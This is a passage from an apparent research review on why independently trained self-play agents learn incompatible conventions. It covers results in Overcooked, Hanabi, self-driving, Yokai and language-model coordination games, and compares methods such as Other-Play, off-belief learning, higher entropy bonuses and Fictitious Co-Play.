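| Layout | Cross-play, ordinary | Gap, ordinary | Cross-play, mixed states | Gap, mixed states |
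|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 210 | −17 | 176 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 175 | −16 | 183 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | 220 | −55 | 230 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | 220 | −12 | 142 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 138 | 112 | 54 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 140 | 60 | 138 |

Recordings of the games show cooks using private codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with a partner from another run, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. In Grounded Coordination, they could have avoided this by pressing the button, but pressing it loses points and using a code doesn't, so self-play favours the code.

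Mixed states helped much less here than in the original kitchens. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank in the wide Test-Time Protocol layout, but mostly because the self-play score fell from 194 to 137. The exception was the simple Demo Cook layout, where the cross-play score rose from 36 to 112. An ingredient in the pot is part of the dish as well as a signal, so an unfamiliar partner is more likely to understand it. Other-Play and a method that trains with a population of partners also left large gaps in most of these layouts.

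### Self-taught drivers

Drivers need conventions about who goes first. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) tested whether separately trained drivers develop incompatible conventions. Each vehicle in the game has its own reward rather than a shared one, earning 1 for reaching its destination and losing 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.

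Training starts with a network that imitates human drivers in one city, such as Boston. Copies of this network then control the vehicles in simulated nine-second scenes on the map of another city, such as Singapore, and improve through self-play. The training objective penalizes the network for assigning low probability to actions that are likely under the original imitation network.

Wang and colleagues did this for three pairs of cities, with five seeds each, and tested all 25 pairings at a total of 48 points in training. At every point, the average success rates in self-play and cross-play, measured as the share of vehicles that reached their destination, were within half a percentage point of each other. At the last point for the move from Boston to Singapore, both were 93.9 per cent.

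Wang and colleagues credit the human data. All the runs start from a policy that already drives like a person, and the penalty keeps them close to it. In terms of the symmetry argument, the initial weights are already biased towards one convention, so chance doesn't have to determine which one the runs learn. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the cross-play tests cover only the runs that used human data. Wang and colleagues also trained five seeds from scratch, without the human data, which reached a success rate of 99 per cent, but those seeds weren't included in the cross-play tests.

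Other features of the task may also keep the runs compatible. The map includes the direction of traffic, so drivers don't have to agree on which side of the road to use, and they have no hidden message to pass on. In a nine-second scene, many vehicles may also reach their destinations without coordinating with others. In that case, the success rate would be a poor measure of whether conventions clash.

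The trained drivers performed worse among vehicles that followed recorded human routes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of conventions, such as merging on the assumption that the other driver will make room. But a recorded vehicle can't react, so the test penalises even a driver that correctly predicts how real people would react.

The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which learned through self-play without human data, also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), drivers trained by self-play alone had at-fault collisions in 2.1 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent when training also used 30 minutes of human driving. The drivers trained by self-play alone sometimes drove through narrow gaps where those trained with human data waited. These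 findings concern compatibility with other road users, and don't establish whether self-play drivers from different seeds would clash.

### Yokai and language models

Yokai is a cooperative card game in which players secretly look at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. Wolski and colleagues used it to compare eleven competent implementations of one learning program. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same implementation and 4.85 between different implementations, so the differences in design added no measurable loss to that caused by the seeds. If the same were true of Hanabi, the four network designs would have little effect on the SAD result. But all the Yokai players trained with Other-Play, so the finding may not hold for ordinary self-play. In Forkel and colleagues' Yokai experiments, an entropy coefficient high enough to make all seeds agree produced very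 poor players, which suggests that seeds diverge at settings that produce better players.

Language models can also fail to agree on a convention. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on nine small cooperative games. One is a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the team 5 points, half of what a correctly read signal earns. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" should naturally mean cat, and GPT-5.2 reasoned that it should naturally mean dog.

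Hayler and colleagues also had models write complete programs for both players, and treated each program like one training run. Halves taken from independently written programs did clearly worse together than the two halves of a single program. More capable models were not reliably better at avoiding this problem. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the safe option more often when they reasoned more, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

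These models received only a description of each game and were not trained on it, so the experiment does not test self-play. Whether language-model teams trained together by reinforcement learning diverge from seed to seed is an open question.

### What predicts a large loss

The best-controlled evidence concerns private signals. Hu and colleagues added the extra prediction task to SAD while keeping the game, the four network designs and the number of seeds the same, and the cross-play score rose by 15 points. Their explanation is that players came to rely more on grounded information. They did not test this, but it fits the results from OvercookedV2, where the gaps were smallest in kitchens whose ingredients reveal the recipe. The OvercookedV2 comparison is weaker because the kitchens also differ in other ways.

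Hidden information gives players a reason to signal, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for incompatible conventions. In Coordination Ring, both cooks see everything, but mixed pairs still lose a quarter of the score after training on mixed states. In the Button Game, only Alice sees the animal, yet a Bob who has learned to read every bulb succeeds with any Alice.

The more incompatible conventions a game has, the less likely two seeds should be to settle on the same one. Hu and colleagues' lever game confirms this in a case where the conventions are easy to count. In larger games, researchers infer the number. Gessler and colleagues, for example, suggest that Cramped Room has few good strategies, based on how well its seeds cooperate. To predict cross-play scores from the number of strategies, someone would have to count the strategies without looking at those scores.

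The effect of memory is also an inference, because ACHA and Rainbow differ in their learning rule, exploration and amount of training as well as in memory. A direct test would be to give Rainbow a longer memory, change nothing else, and check whether different seeds still lead to similar policies.

Larger teams should do worse when each player comes from a separate run, because every added player is another chance for a mismatch. The Hanabi experiments don't measure this effect. Bard and colleagues' mixed teams did badly with both two and four players, but their four-player teams combined only two runs, while Forkel and colleagues' four-player teams combined four. A fair comparison would use the same learning program for every team size and take each player from a different run.

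## Training methods that make different seeds agree

In ordinary self-play, agents score as well with a private code as with one a stranger could follow, because each agent's partner is a copy that knows the code. Designers have tried to make separate runs compatible by changing the partner's labels, how the learner interprets its partner's moves, the reward for acting randomly, and the number of training tasks. Each change has raised cross-play scores, in Hanabi almost to the level of self-play scores, but each also has known failures.

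### Other-Play

Other-Play trains a policy with a copy of itself that uses shuffled labels. For two players, Hu and colleagues replace the self-play objective J(π1, π2) with

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π1, φ(π2))

Here φ is a symmetry of the game, drawn uniformly at random, and φ(π2) is the second player's policy relabelled by φ. By the symmetry argument, separate self-play runs produce all the relabelled versions of a policy equally often. The Other-Play score is therefore the average score a policy would get with partners drawn from its own relabelled versions.

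In the ten-lever game, a policy that always pulls one of the nine levers worth 1 has an Other-Play score of 1/9, because its relabelled copy pulls the same lever one time in nine. The tenth lever is the only one worth 0.9, so every symmetry leaves it in place, and a policy that pulls it scores 0.9 with any relabelled copy. Other-Play therefore favours the tenth lever, which agents trained successfully by self-play never pull. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with 30 seeds, Other-Play agents coordinated on the tenth lever both in training and with partners from other runs.

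Other-Play needs an option that stands out from the others. If all ten levers give a reward of 1, every policy has an Other-Play score of 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes this as a lack of any signal to coordinate on, and trains agents to use what their partner is attending to as the signal.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 permutations of the five colours as the symmetries. The learning algorithm stays the same, but at the start of each training game the program draws a separate permutation for each player. It uses this permutation to relabel the colours in everything the player observes before the network receives it, and to translate the player's colour hints back before they reach the simulator. One player's red may therefore be the other's blue, and the pairing changes from game to game. If one player starts using "red" to mean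 "play your newest card", the partner receives different colours in different games, so the code brings no reliable reward and training does not reinforce it.

The table lists the two-player results alongside the SAD results given earlier. Each row again covers twelve players, and the extra task is still card prediction.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst player |
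|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play barely lowered the self-play score. On its own, it raised the cross-play score by nearly 13 points, slightly less than the extra task did, and combining the two worked best. Other-Play alone still left a gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores. The worst player's fifth-card convention, described earlier, explains part of that gap.

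Hu and colleagues also tested two artificial Hanabi players with 20 people from a board-game club, who knew the game but were not experts. Each person played one game with a player trained with Other-Play and the extra task, and one with the public SAD player. Nobody told them how either had been trained or what strategy it used. Hu and colleagues had picked both artificial players for their cross-play scores. To reduce the influence of luck, they used each deck once with each artificial player, with a different person each time, and alternated which artificial player came first.

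People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play player and 9.15 with the SAD player. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with Other-Play and 85 per cent with SAD, though teams in this trial kept their points when they did. The Other-Play player did better on 15 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Hu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004, which leaves out the ties. Counting the ties against Other-Play would raise it to about 0.02.

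The trial tested only one player from each method, so it is better evidence about those two players than about the methods. It also gives a reason not to rely on agreement between seeds alone. The SAD player averaged 20.99 with players from other seeds, under the harsher rule that a lost game scores zero, but less than half that with people.

### Unknown symmetries and tied optima

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. In Hanabi the colours are obviously interchangeable, but the symmetries of a less familiar game may be hard to list. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead uses play to learn relabellings that leave the expected return of policies unchanged, a wider class than the symmetries of the rules. Separate runs coordinated better when Other-Play used these learned relabellings than when it used the exact symmetries. The method considers only one-to-one relabellings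 of actions and observations, and its success depends heavily on which policies it learns them from. Forkel and colleagues add that the learned symmetries are approximate and that the search may miss some.

Even a complete list of the game's symmetries would not be enough, because several incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score. Treutlein and colleagues prove this with a two-round lever game that scores 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. With shuffled labels, the players cannot agree on a lever for the first round, so they choose at random and match half the time. Each then sees what the other chose. After a mismatch, they choose at random again. After a match, they can coordinate by both repeating their choice or by both switching, and no relabelling of the levers turns one rule into the other.

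Both rules have an expected score of 0.5, because the first round averages 0 and the second scores 1 after a match and averages 0 after a mismatch. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after a match, so their expected score is −0.5. In a population split evenly between the two rules, random pairs average 0, no better than players who choose at random in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this, rather than incomplete training, may explain the 8-point gap that Other-Play left in Hanabi.

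Treutlein and colleagues break the tie in the same way in every run. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play and ranks them using a second, untrained neural network, whose random weights come from a fixed seed that all the designers share. The network turns the record of each game into a number, and a policy's rank depends on its average over its games. To keep labels from affecting the result, the program first rewrites each record so that it contains only the pattern of repetitions. In the two-round game, choosing the best-ranked of 32 policies brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical maximum. They also prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal if designers can share an algorithm but no labels.

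They still reject it as an answer to zero-shot coordination, because designers who agree in advance on an arbitrary ranking have in effect agreed on a convention. A shared preference for simple rules would be less arbitrary, and might justify repeating a choice that has just worked. In other games, no tie-breaking rule helps, because every optimal policy is arbitrary. In Treutlein and colleagues' three-round game, one player has an extra task, which makes the two players distinguishable. The best Other-Play policies use this difference to decide who changes levers after a mismatch, although the task gives no reason to choose one player over the other.

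Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, under which designers may agree on the general idea of a learning algorithm but not on its code, parameters or seeds. Wolski and colleagues later tested Other-Play across different implementations for the same reason.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) describes a method that needs no list of symmetries. At every move, the method evaluates actions as if a fixed policy, π0, had chosen all past actions and the policy in training, π1, will choose all future ones. If π0 acts at random, a red hint still establishes which cards are red, but the partner's choice of that hint carries no further information, so a private code cannot form. Useful hints still improve the score because the partner will act on their literal content. In practice, one network guesses the player's hidden hand from the history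 as if π0 had produced it. The program then simulates the action and the partner's reply in a game with the guessed hand, and uses the result to train π1. If π0 and a small amount of randomness in the choice of actions are fixed, π1 is unique and does not depend on the seed, because the values of the last move depend only on the fixed beliefs, and the values of earlier moves depend only on those beliefs and on later moves.

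A player that infers nothing from its partner's choices misses useful information, so the method repeats the process. Level 2 interprets past actions as if level 1 had chosen them, level 3 as if level 2 had, and so on. Conventions return, but in the same order for every seed. Over five seeds of two-player Hanabi, level 1 averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, and level 4 averaged 24.10 and 23.76. Other-Play with the same network and the extra task reached 24.14 and 21.77. The difference was larger when the partner was an unfamiliar kind, a network trained to imitate human players. With that partner, level 4 scored 16.76 and Other-Play 8.55.

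The uniqueness proof requires players to take turns. In the matching game both players choose at once, so there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Letting the players choose in sequence, with the first choice hidden until the second is made, doesn't help in the ten-lever game, where *Expected Return Symmetries* reports complete failure. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each lever that pays 1 has an expected value of 0.1, and the lever that pays 0.9 has an expected value of only 0.09.

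The network that guesses hidden hands is another weak point, because it is trained on games at one level and then used on games at the next, where play is better and situations differ. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) deliberately made this problem severe by using a version of Hanabi with two lives and no automatic check on the guesses. The share of steps at which the network guessed a possible hand fell to 83 per cent, but it stayed above 99.5 per cent when the network also trained on situations from the next level's games. In ordinary two-player Hanabi, a related method from the same paper reached a cross-play score of 24.30, the record until Forkel and colleagues beat it with plain self-play.

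### A higher reward for random play

Forkel and colleagues, who first posted their work in November 2025, changed only the entropy coefficient. The matching game shows why raising it can make seeds agree. Let p again be the probability of choosing A, and let each of the two copies receive a bonus of α times the entropy H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The objective becomes

p² + (1 − p)² + 2αH(p)

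Its slope is zero where

2p − 1 = α ln(p / (1 − p))

The balance point, p = 0.5, always satisfies this, and the curvature there is 4 − 8α. If α is below 1/2, the curvature is positive, so p = 0.5 is a minimum and training moves away from it to one of two maxima. If α is above 1/2, p = 0.5 is the only maximum, and every run ends there. The table assumes training has finished.

| α | Solutions for p | Reward with own copy | Reward with a policy from the other solution |
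|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 or 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.76 or 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| above 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.5 | no other solution |

If half the seeds reach each solution, the average cross-play reward is 0.5 in every row. The bonus removes the clash without raising the average, because this game has no option that works with every partner.

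It does help in the three-action game described earlier, in which action 3 always pays 1. If the partner plays actions 1 and 2 equally often, the gains and losses from playing either one cancel out. Either action then pays 1 only when the partner chooses action 3, so action 3 is the best choice. In experiments with five seeds per setting, policies still split between actions 1 and 2 at a coefficient of 1.0, but they all preferred action 3 at 1.2.

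### The theorem and its correction

Forkel and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every Dec-POMDP with finitely many states, actions and steps. Each such game has a threshold for the entropy coefficient. Above it, training has only one possible end point, reaches it from any initial policy, and ends with a policy that treats symmetric alternatives alike. The proof makes two assumptions that real training does not meet:

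- The policy is a table with a separate adjustable number for every action after every possible history. A neural network uses the same weights for many histories.
- The policy follows the exact gradient continuously. Real programs estimate the gradient from sampled games and take steps of a finite size.

When the coefficient is very large, the reward hardly matters, and the only end point is a policy that acts uniformly at random. The proof shows that as the coefficient decreases, this end point shifts gradually and at first remains the only one. While it is the only one, it must be symmetric, because relabelling an end point always gives an end point and so must leave this one unchanged.

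An earlier version of the paper also claimed that training with noisy estimates and finite steps would almost surely reach this policy. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof, could not repair it, and withdrew the claim, though they still conjecture that it is true. The remaining result is that if step-by-step training with exact gradients settles anywhere above the threshold, it can only settle at the one end point.

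The form of the bonus also matters. The theorem covers the kind PPO uses, which makes each choice more random in the situations that arise. Another common method also rewards a policy for reaching situations where it can act more randomly later. If a score of 2 in the three-action game led to an extra round with ten meaningless actions, matching on action 1 or 2 would bring a larger bonus. A higher coefficient would then strengthen the incentive to settle on one of those actions.

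### Taking the likeliest action

A policy trained with a high coefficient plays too randomly to score well, so Forkel and colleagues have each player always take its most probable action after training. At the theorem's end point, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q(a)/α), where α is the coefficient and Q(a) is the action's expected return given how all the players currently act. Claus and Boutilier's agents used the same formula, with the temperature T in place of α. If one action is worth 10 and another 9, a policy with a coefficient of 10 picks the better one only 52 per cent of the time, but it still ranks them correctly. Always taking the most probable action removes the randomness, and the seeds still agree because they all rank the actions the same way.

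The Hanabi results come from policies that play this way. Forkel and colleagues used the coefficient that had worked best in a preliminary comparison, 0.05, and trained new seeds with it so that a lucky first batch would not inflate the score. For five players, they used a coefficient of 0.08 and five seeds. They used four seeds for each of the other settings.

| Players | Self-play, coefficient 0.01 | Cross-play, coefficient 0.01 | Self-play, higher coefficient | Cross-play, higher coefficient |
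|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher coefficient lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. With four players, mixed teams almost always failed at the lower coefficient but did nearly as well as unmixed teams at the higher one. With five players, a network whose memory receives only public information nearly closed the gap, scoring 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play.

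The two-player gain is uncertain because the low-coefficient runs vary widely. In another experiment with a coefficient of 0.01 and apparently the same other settings, four seeds averaged 22.78 in cross-play, compared with 15.45 here. The matching experiment at 0.05 gave 24.48, almost exactly the figure in the table. For larger teams, this kind of variation is far too small to explain the gain.

A high coefficient is not enough by itself. PPO scores an action partly by the rewards that followed and partly by a second network's estimate of future rewards, and a setting called λ controls the mix. At low values, training relies heavily on the estimate, and if the estimate happens to be higher for one colour, the policy may come to favour that colour too. With the coefficient at 0.05, a λ of 0.5 gave 24.43 in self-play but 7.94 in cross-play, while a λ of 0.9 closed the gap between self-play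 and cross-play. At 1.0, where the estimate is not used, the seeds agreed but scored only 14.96. Networks without memory also needed a much higher coefficient than networks with memory before their seeds agreed.

In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play scores could keep rising up to an entropy coefficient of 0.5, whereas the earlier studies they cite used between 0.005 and 0.1. A higher coefficient may help by removing incompatible conventions. It may also help because a policy that acts more randomly visits more of the kitchen during training, and unfamiliar states cause much of the gap between seeds in the standard layouts. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

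### Agreement on a poor policy

At a high coefficient, the ranking of actions is correct only for partners who play randomly, but a good plan may need a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of the cat-and-dog game. Besides signalling, Alice can give up points to let Bob see the animal, or she can end the game and receive 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and receive 1 point. If showing the animal takes away 3 points, the best policy that doesn't depend on a code is for Alice to show it and Bob to name it, which scores 10 − 3 = 7 points. All seeds trained with coefficients between 8.1 and 8.5 learned this policy.

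If showing the animal subtracts 8 points, the same plan is still the best one without a code, but it earns only 2 points. The formula for action probabilities explains why training doesn't find it. At a coefficient of 8.3, when Bob can see the animal, he names it correctly with probability 0.70, names it wrongly with probability 0.06, and otherwise declines, which is worth about 6.6 points. Subtracting 3 leaves Alice with 3.6, more than the 1 point for ending the game. Subtracting 8 leaves her with −1.4, so she ends the game. Bob would have to be more reliable for Alice to gain by showing the animal during training. That requires a coefficient below about 4, but at low coefficients different seeds adopt opposite codes, so no coefficient produces the best policy that all seeds could share.

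High entropy can also lead policies to avoid an option that stands out. In another of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two players earn 3 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and 2 if they both choose action 3. With a nearly random partner, actions 1 and 2 are each worth about 1 and action 3 about 0.67. Policies therefore choose at random between actions 1 and 2 and earn 1.5 on average, although they would earn 2 if both chose action 3. The ten-lever game has the same structure, so high entropy would lead policies away from the 0.9 lever that Other-Play finds.

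The comparison with Other-Play is different in the two-round lever game. After a match in the first round, the second round is another matching game. Above the threshold, the second game's only solution is to choose at random, so the players never learn to repeat their first choice or to switch. All seeds agree, but they score 0, although either rule would have scored 0.5.

Results from the card game Yokai suggest that this problem is not limited to toy games. Forkel and colleagues trained 16 seeds at each coefficient on the three-by-three version. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at coefficients so high that the policies could barely learn to play, and having them take their most likely action did not help.

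### Training across many environments

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary self-play but varies the task. A rule such as "put the onion on the third counter from the left" is useless if the kitchen changes every game, so training should favour habits that work across many kitchens.

Jha and colleagues began with a small grid game in which two agents start on opposite sides and must each reach a different green square. On a fixed grid, self-play agents settle on who goes up and who goes down, and agents from different runs often head for the same square. The researchers then trained agents with new positions for the squares and players in every game, leaving out the fixed grid. When tested on that grid with partners from other seeds, these agents scored 0.931 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.955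 for an ideal player that always responds correctly to its partner.

Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens, and used it to train agents from six seeds for three billion steps each. They kept the five standard layouts out of training, but on those layouts their agents still had higher average cross-play scores than agents trained specifically on each one, including some trained with a population of partners. On 100 other kitchens that no agent had seen, the agents trained on a single layout scored zero.

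Jha and colleagues point out that cross-play scores could be high because agents from all the seeds had learned the same habit, such as always circling clockwise. They therefore also paired agents from different training methods, and the agents trained on many kitchens did well with these partners too. In games with 80 people on two of the standard layouts, the agents trained on many kitchens scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, but lower than agents from the best method that trained on the layout itself.

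Changing the environment only removes conventions that depend on a particular environment. A rule such as "go to the left-hand goal" works on any map, and another seed may learn "go to the right-hand goal" just as easily. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found this kind of problem in a foraging game where two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions did well with new positions, but their scores dropped when the partner came from another seed. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a population of partners.

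The same paper also found differences between seeds in Overcooked. The agents described earlier, which preferred different directions around Coordination Ring, had all trained on generated kitchens. They also differed in Counter Circuit.

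## Whether a set of seeds is a diverse set of partners

Differences between seeds cause trouble when the agents have to work together, but they may be useful in training. An agent that practises with policies from many separate runs meets many conventions, and can learn to recognise which one its partner follows. Such a partner population takes no extra design work, since the programmer changes only the seed. The argument that it will be diverse enough rests on four premises:

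- The game has several conventions that don't work together.
- Self-play reaches each of them with a fair probability.
- The population has enough seeds to include them.
- The partners the agent meets later resemble some of those in the population.

### Whether the game has several conventions

Some games leave little room for seeds to learn incompatible conventions. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, Gessler and colleagues found that mixed pairs of seeds scored within two points of pairs from the same run. The drivers that Wang and colleagues trained by self-play in new cities did as well with other seeds as with their own copies.

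Other games clearly have several conventions, especially Hanabi. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) found that self-play could settle on incompatible conventions in a traffic game, a task combining navigation and communication, and a Stag Hunt, where players take a joint risk for a larger reward. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) trained teams with five learning algorithms on StarCraft battles and a predator-prey task, and teams that mixed agents from different seeds scored lower than teams that had trained together. The paper kept only tasks where this effect was significant, because the study required teammates with distinct habits, so its results show that the effect exists outside card and kitchen games, but not how common it is.

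A population can be useful even if the game has only one convention. Partners from other runs take slightly different paths and lead the learner into states it would not meet when playing with a copy of itself. In the standard kitchens, unfamiliar states cause much of the gap between seeds, so some of the benefit of training with many seeds probably comes from practicing in more states.

### How many conventions the seeds find

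Suppose that a run reaches a certain convention with probability p. Then n independent seeds all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If there are k equally likely conventions, each has p = 1/k, and the average number that n seeds find is

k × [1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ]

If each seed is equally likely to lead to any of ten conventions, ten seeds produce an average of 6.5 different conventions, because some seeds lead to the same one. It takes about 29 seeds on average to produce all ten, and 51 seeds to have a 95 per cent chance of doing so.

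When conventions are not equally likely, the rarer ones take many more seeds to find. If 90 per cent of runs reach one convention and 10 per cent reach another, it takes 29 seeds to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the rarer one. For a convention that a run reaches with small probability p, the same chance takes about 3/p seeds.

| Share of runs that reach the convention | Chance that 8 seeds miss it | Chance that 32 seeds miss it | Seeds needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding it |
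|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.004 | almost 0 | 5 |
| 10 per cent | 0.43 | 0.03 | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 0.92 | 0.72 | 299 |
| none | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

Teiletche and colleagues provide a rare direct count of how many different strategies a set of seeds covers. In their rendezvous game, two players earn a reward for meeting at any one of four equally good landmarks around a circle. They ran five experiments with four self-play seeds each and recorded where each policy most often met its own copy. On average, the four seeds in an experiment covered 2.8 of the four landmarks. Only one experiment covered all four, and in another all four seeds chose the western landmark.

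This is almost exactly what fair draws would produce, although Teiletche and colleagues describe it as a collapse to a few conventions. The formula gives an expected 2.73 distinct landmarks for four seeds. Over all 20 policies, the landmarks were chosen 4, 3, 7 and 6 times, which is also compatible with equal probabilities. Four fair draws all pick the same landmark once in 64 times, so the chance of seeing this at least once in five experiments is about 8 per cent. Self-play reached every convention in this game with a fair probability, and the populations lacked variety because four seeds are too few.

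Hanabi needs far more seeds, because a convention that assigns the five colours to the five card positions has 120 equally likely versions, and 32 seeds would find about 28 of them. Once the symmetries are known, though, a program can relabel one trained policy to produce the other 119 without more training. Other-Play uses the same kind of relabelling during training. Extra seeds are more useful for finding conventions with a different structure, which relabelling can't produce. Some of these may be very rare.

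An agent may also fail to learn a convention that is in its training population. Suppose that, in the matching game, seven partners always choose A and one always chooses B. If the agent plays a single round with each partner, its best response is always to choose A, just as it would be without the eighth partner. This earns 7/8 on average and nothing with the eighth partner. If the agent plays ten rounds with each partner and remembers the first, it can try A and switch to B after a mismatch, so it loses only one round with the eighth partner. The agent therefore needs memory, or some other way to tell its partners apart, and a game long enough to use that information.

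### Fictitious Co-Play

The strongest case for seeds comes from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages:

1. The program trains 32 policies by self-play, each with its own seed. It saves a copy of each one before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end, which gives 96 partners.
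2. It freezes the weights of all 96 partners and trains a new agent with partners drawn at random from among them. The agent learns an approximate best response to the whole mixture.

Because the partners can't change, the agent has to adapt to them. Strouse and colleagues expected partners trained from separate seeds to follow different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet head-on. The saved copies, called checkpoints, add partners with different levels of skill without extra training. An untrained copy moves at random and a half-trained one makes mistakes, so the agent also learns to help partners who play badly. The agent's network has a memory, so it can respond to what its partner has done so far.

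Strouse and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing the checkpoints, varying the design of the partners' networks, or doing both. The population always contained 32 separately trained policies. The table shows the number of soups delivered in a 540-step game, averaged over five Overcooked kitchens and five training seeds for the final agent.

| Test partner | Seeds and checkpoints | Seeds only | Seeds, checkpoints and varied networks | Seeds and varied networks |
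|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of varied design and skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the checkpoints, the score with the human-like partner fell by more than half, even though the population still included all 32 seeds. Fully trained policies from different seeds were therefore not diverse enough by themselves. Varying the network designs recovered part of the loss, possibly because different designs lead to different conventions. But some of the networks were very narrow or had no memory, so they may just have added weaker players. The comparison doesn't measure what the seeds contribute, because the number of seeds was the same throughout.

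In a trial with 114 people, each person played 20 one-minute games with artificial partners. People delivered more soups with FCP agents than with self-play agents, agents from a jointly trained population, or agents trained with a model of human play. They also preferred the FCP agents to each of the others. As before, removing the checkpoints lowered the score significantly.

Two patterns in the recordings may explain this. People often stood still, which fully trained self-play partners rarely do, but the FCP agents had met this behaviour in training. The FCP agents also used the two cooking pots almost equally, choosing their favourite 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent for people. The other artificial partners strongly preferred one pot. Different seeds may favour different pots, which would give an agent trained with all of them a reason to use both. The even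 pot use is the most direct sign in the trial that the seeds themselves helped, though this explanation is untested.

Strouse and colleagues described training and selecting diverse partners as a slow, manual process open to the researchers' own biases. They also warned that extending the method to more complex games might require an unrealistically large population of partners.

### Partners that self-play never produces

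A larger population helps only with conventions that self-play sometimes reaches. For example, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, ran Fictitious Co-Play in an Overcooked kitchen that accepts soups made from three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many more moves. Every policy in the population cooked only onion soup, and so did the final agent.

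A person who dislikes onions might carry only tomatoes. When paired with such a partner, the agent kept adding onions to the pot, and the mixed soups were worthless. Tomato soup is a workable convention because two cooks who both make it earn rewards, but it is slower than onion soup, so self-play did not favor it. In the formula above, p is therefore effectively zero, and training more seeds would have produced more agents that cook onion soup.

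Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to the method's assumption that later partners want exactly what the game rewards, so they train some partners with hidden preferences of their own. Ni and colleagues also use random extra rewards, rather than seeds alone, to build their partner population. Strouse and colleagues had already noted that their method could produce poor partners if a task's reward did not fit how people approach it.

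Teiletche and colleagues report a similar gap in another Overcooked kitchen, where the program rewards each step of making a soup. Their 20 self-play policies mostly fetched onions and put them in the pot. Agents trained with these partners never had to load onions themselves, and FCP agents scored zero with two scripted partners that only collect and serve soup. This result is weaker evidence than the tomato example because the self-play policies had not finished learning the game. They essentially never served a soup, even with their own copies. Better training might have produced partners that take other roles.

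Similar test partners can hide such gaps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, point out that self-play agents used for testing often don't differ from those used for training. An agent could do well with a hundred new partners that cook with onions and still fail with a person who picks up a tomato. The premise that later partners resemble the population held up much better in the kitchens that Strouse and colleagues used. Their agents delivered nearly as many soups with the human-like partner as with new self-play agents, and did well with real people.

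### Fictitious Co-Play in later comparisons

Fictitious Co-Play now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods. Gessler and colleagues tested it in the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, where one cook knows the recipe and the other doesn't. They used eight seeds and three checkpoints per seed for each final agent. They then paired ten of these final agents with one another.

| Kitchen | FCP, cross-play | Ordinary self-play, cross-play | Other-Play, cross-play |
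|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | −55 | 4 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 6 | −12 | −9 |
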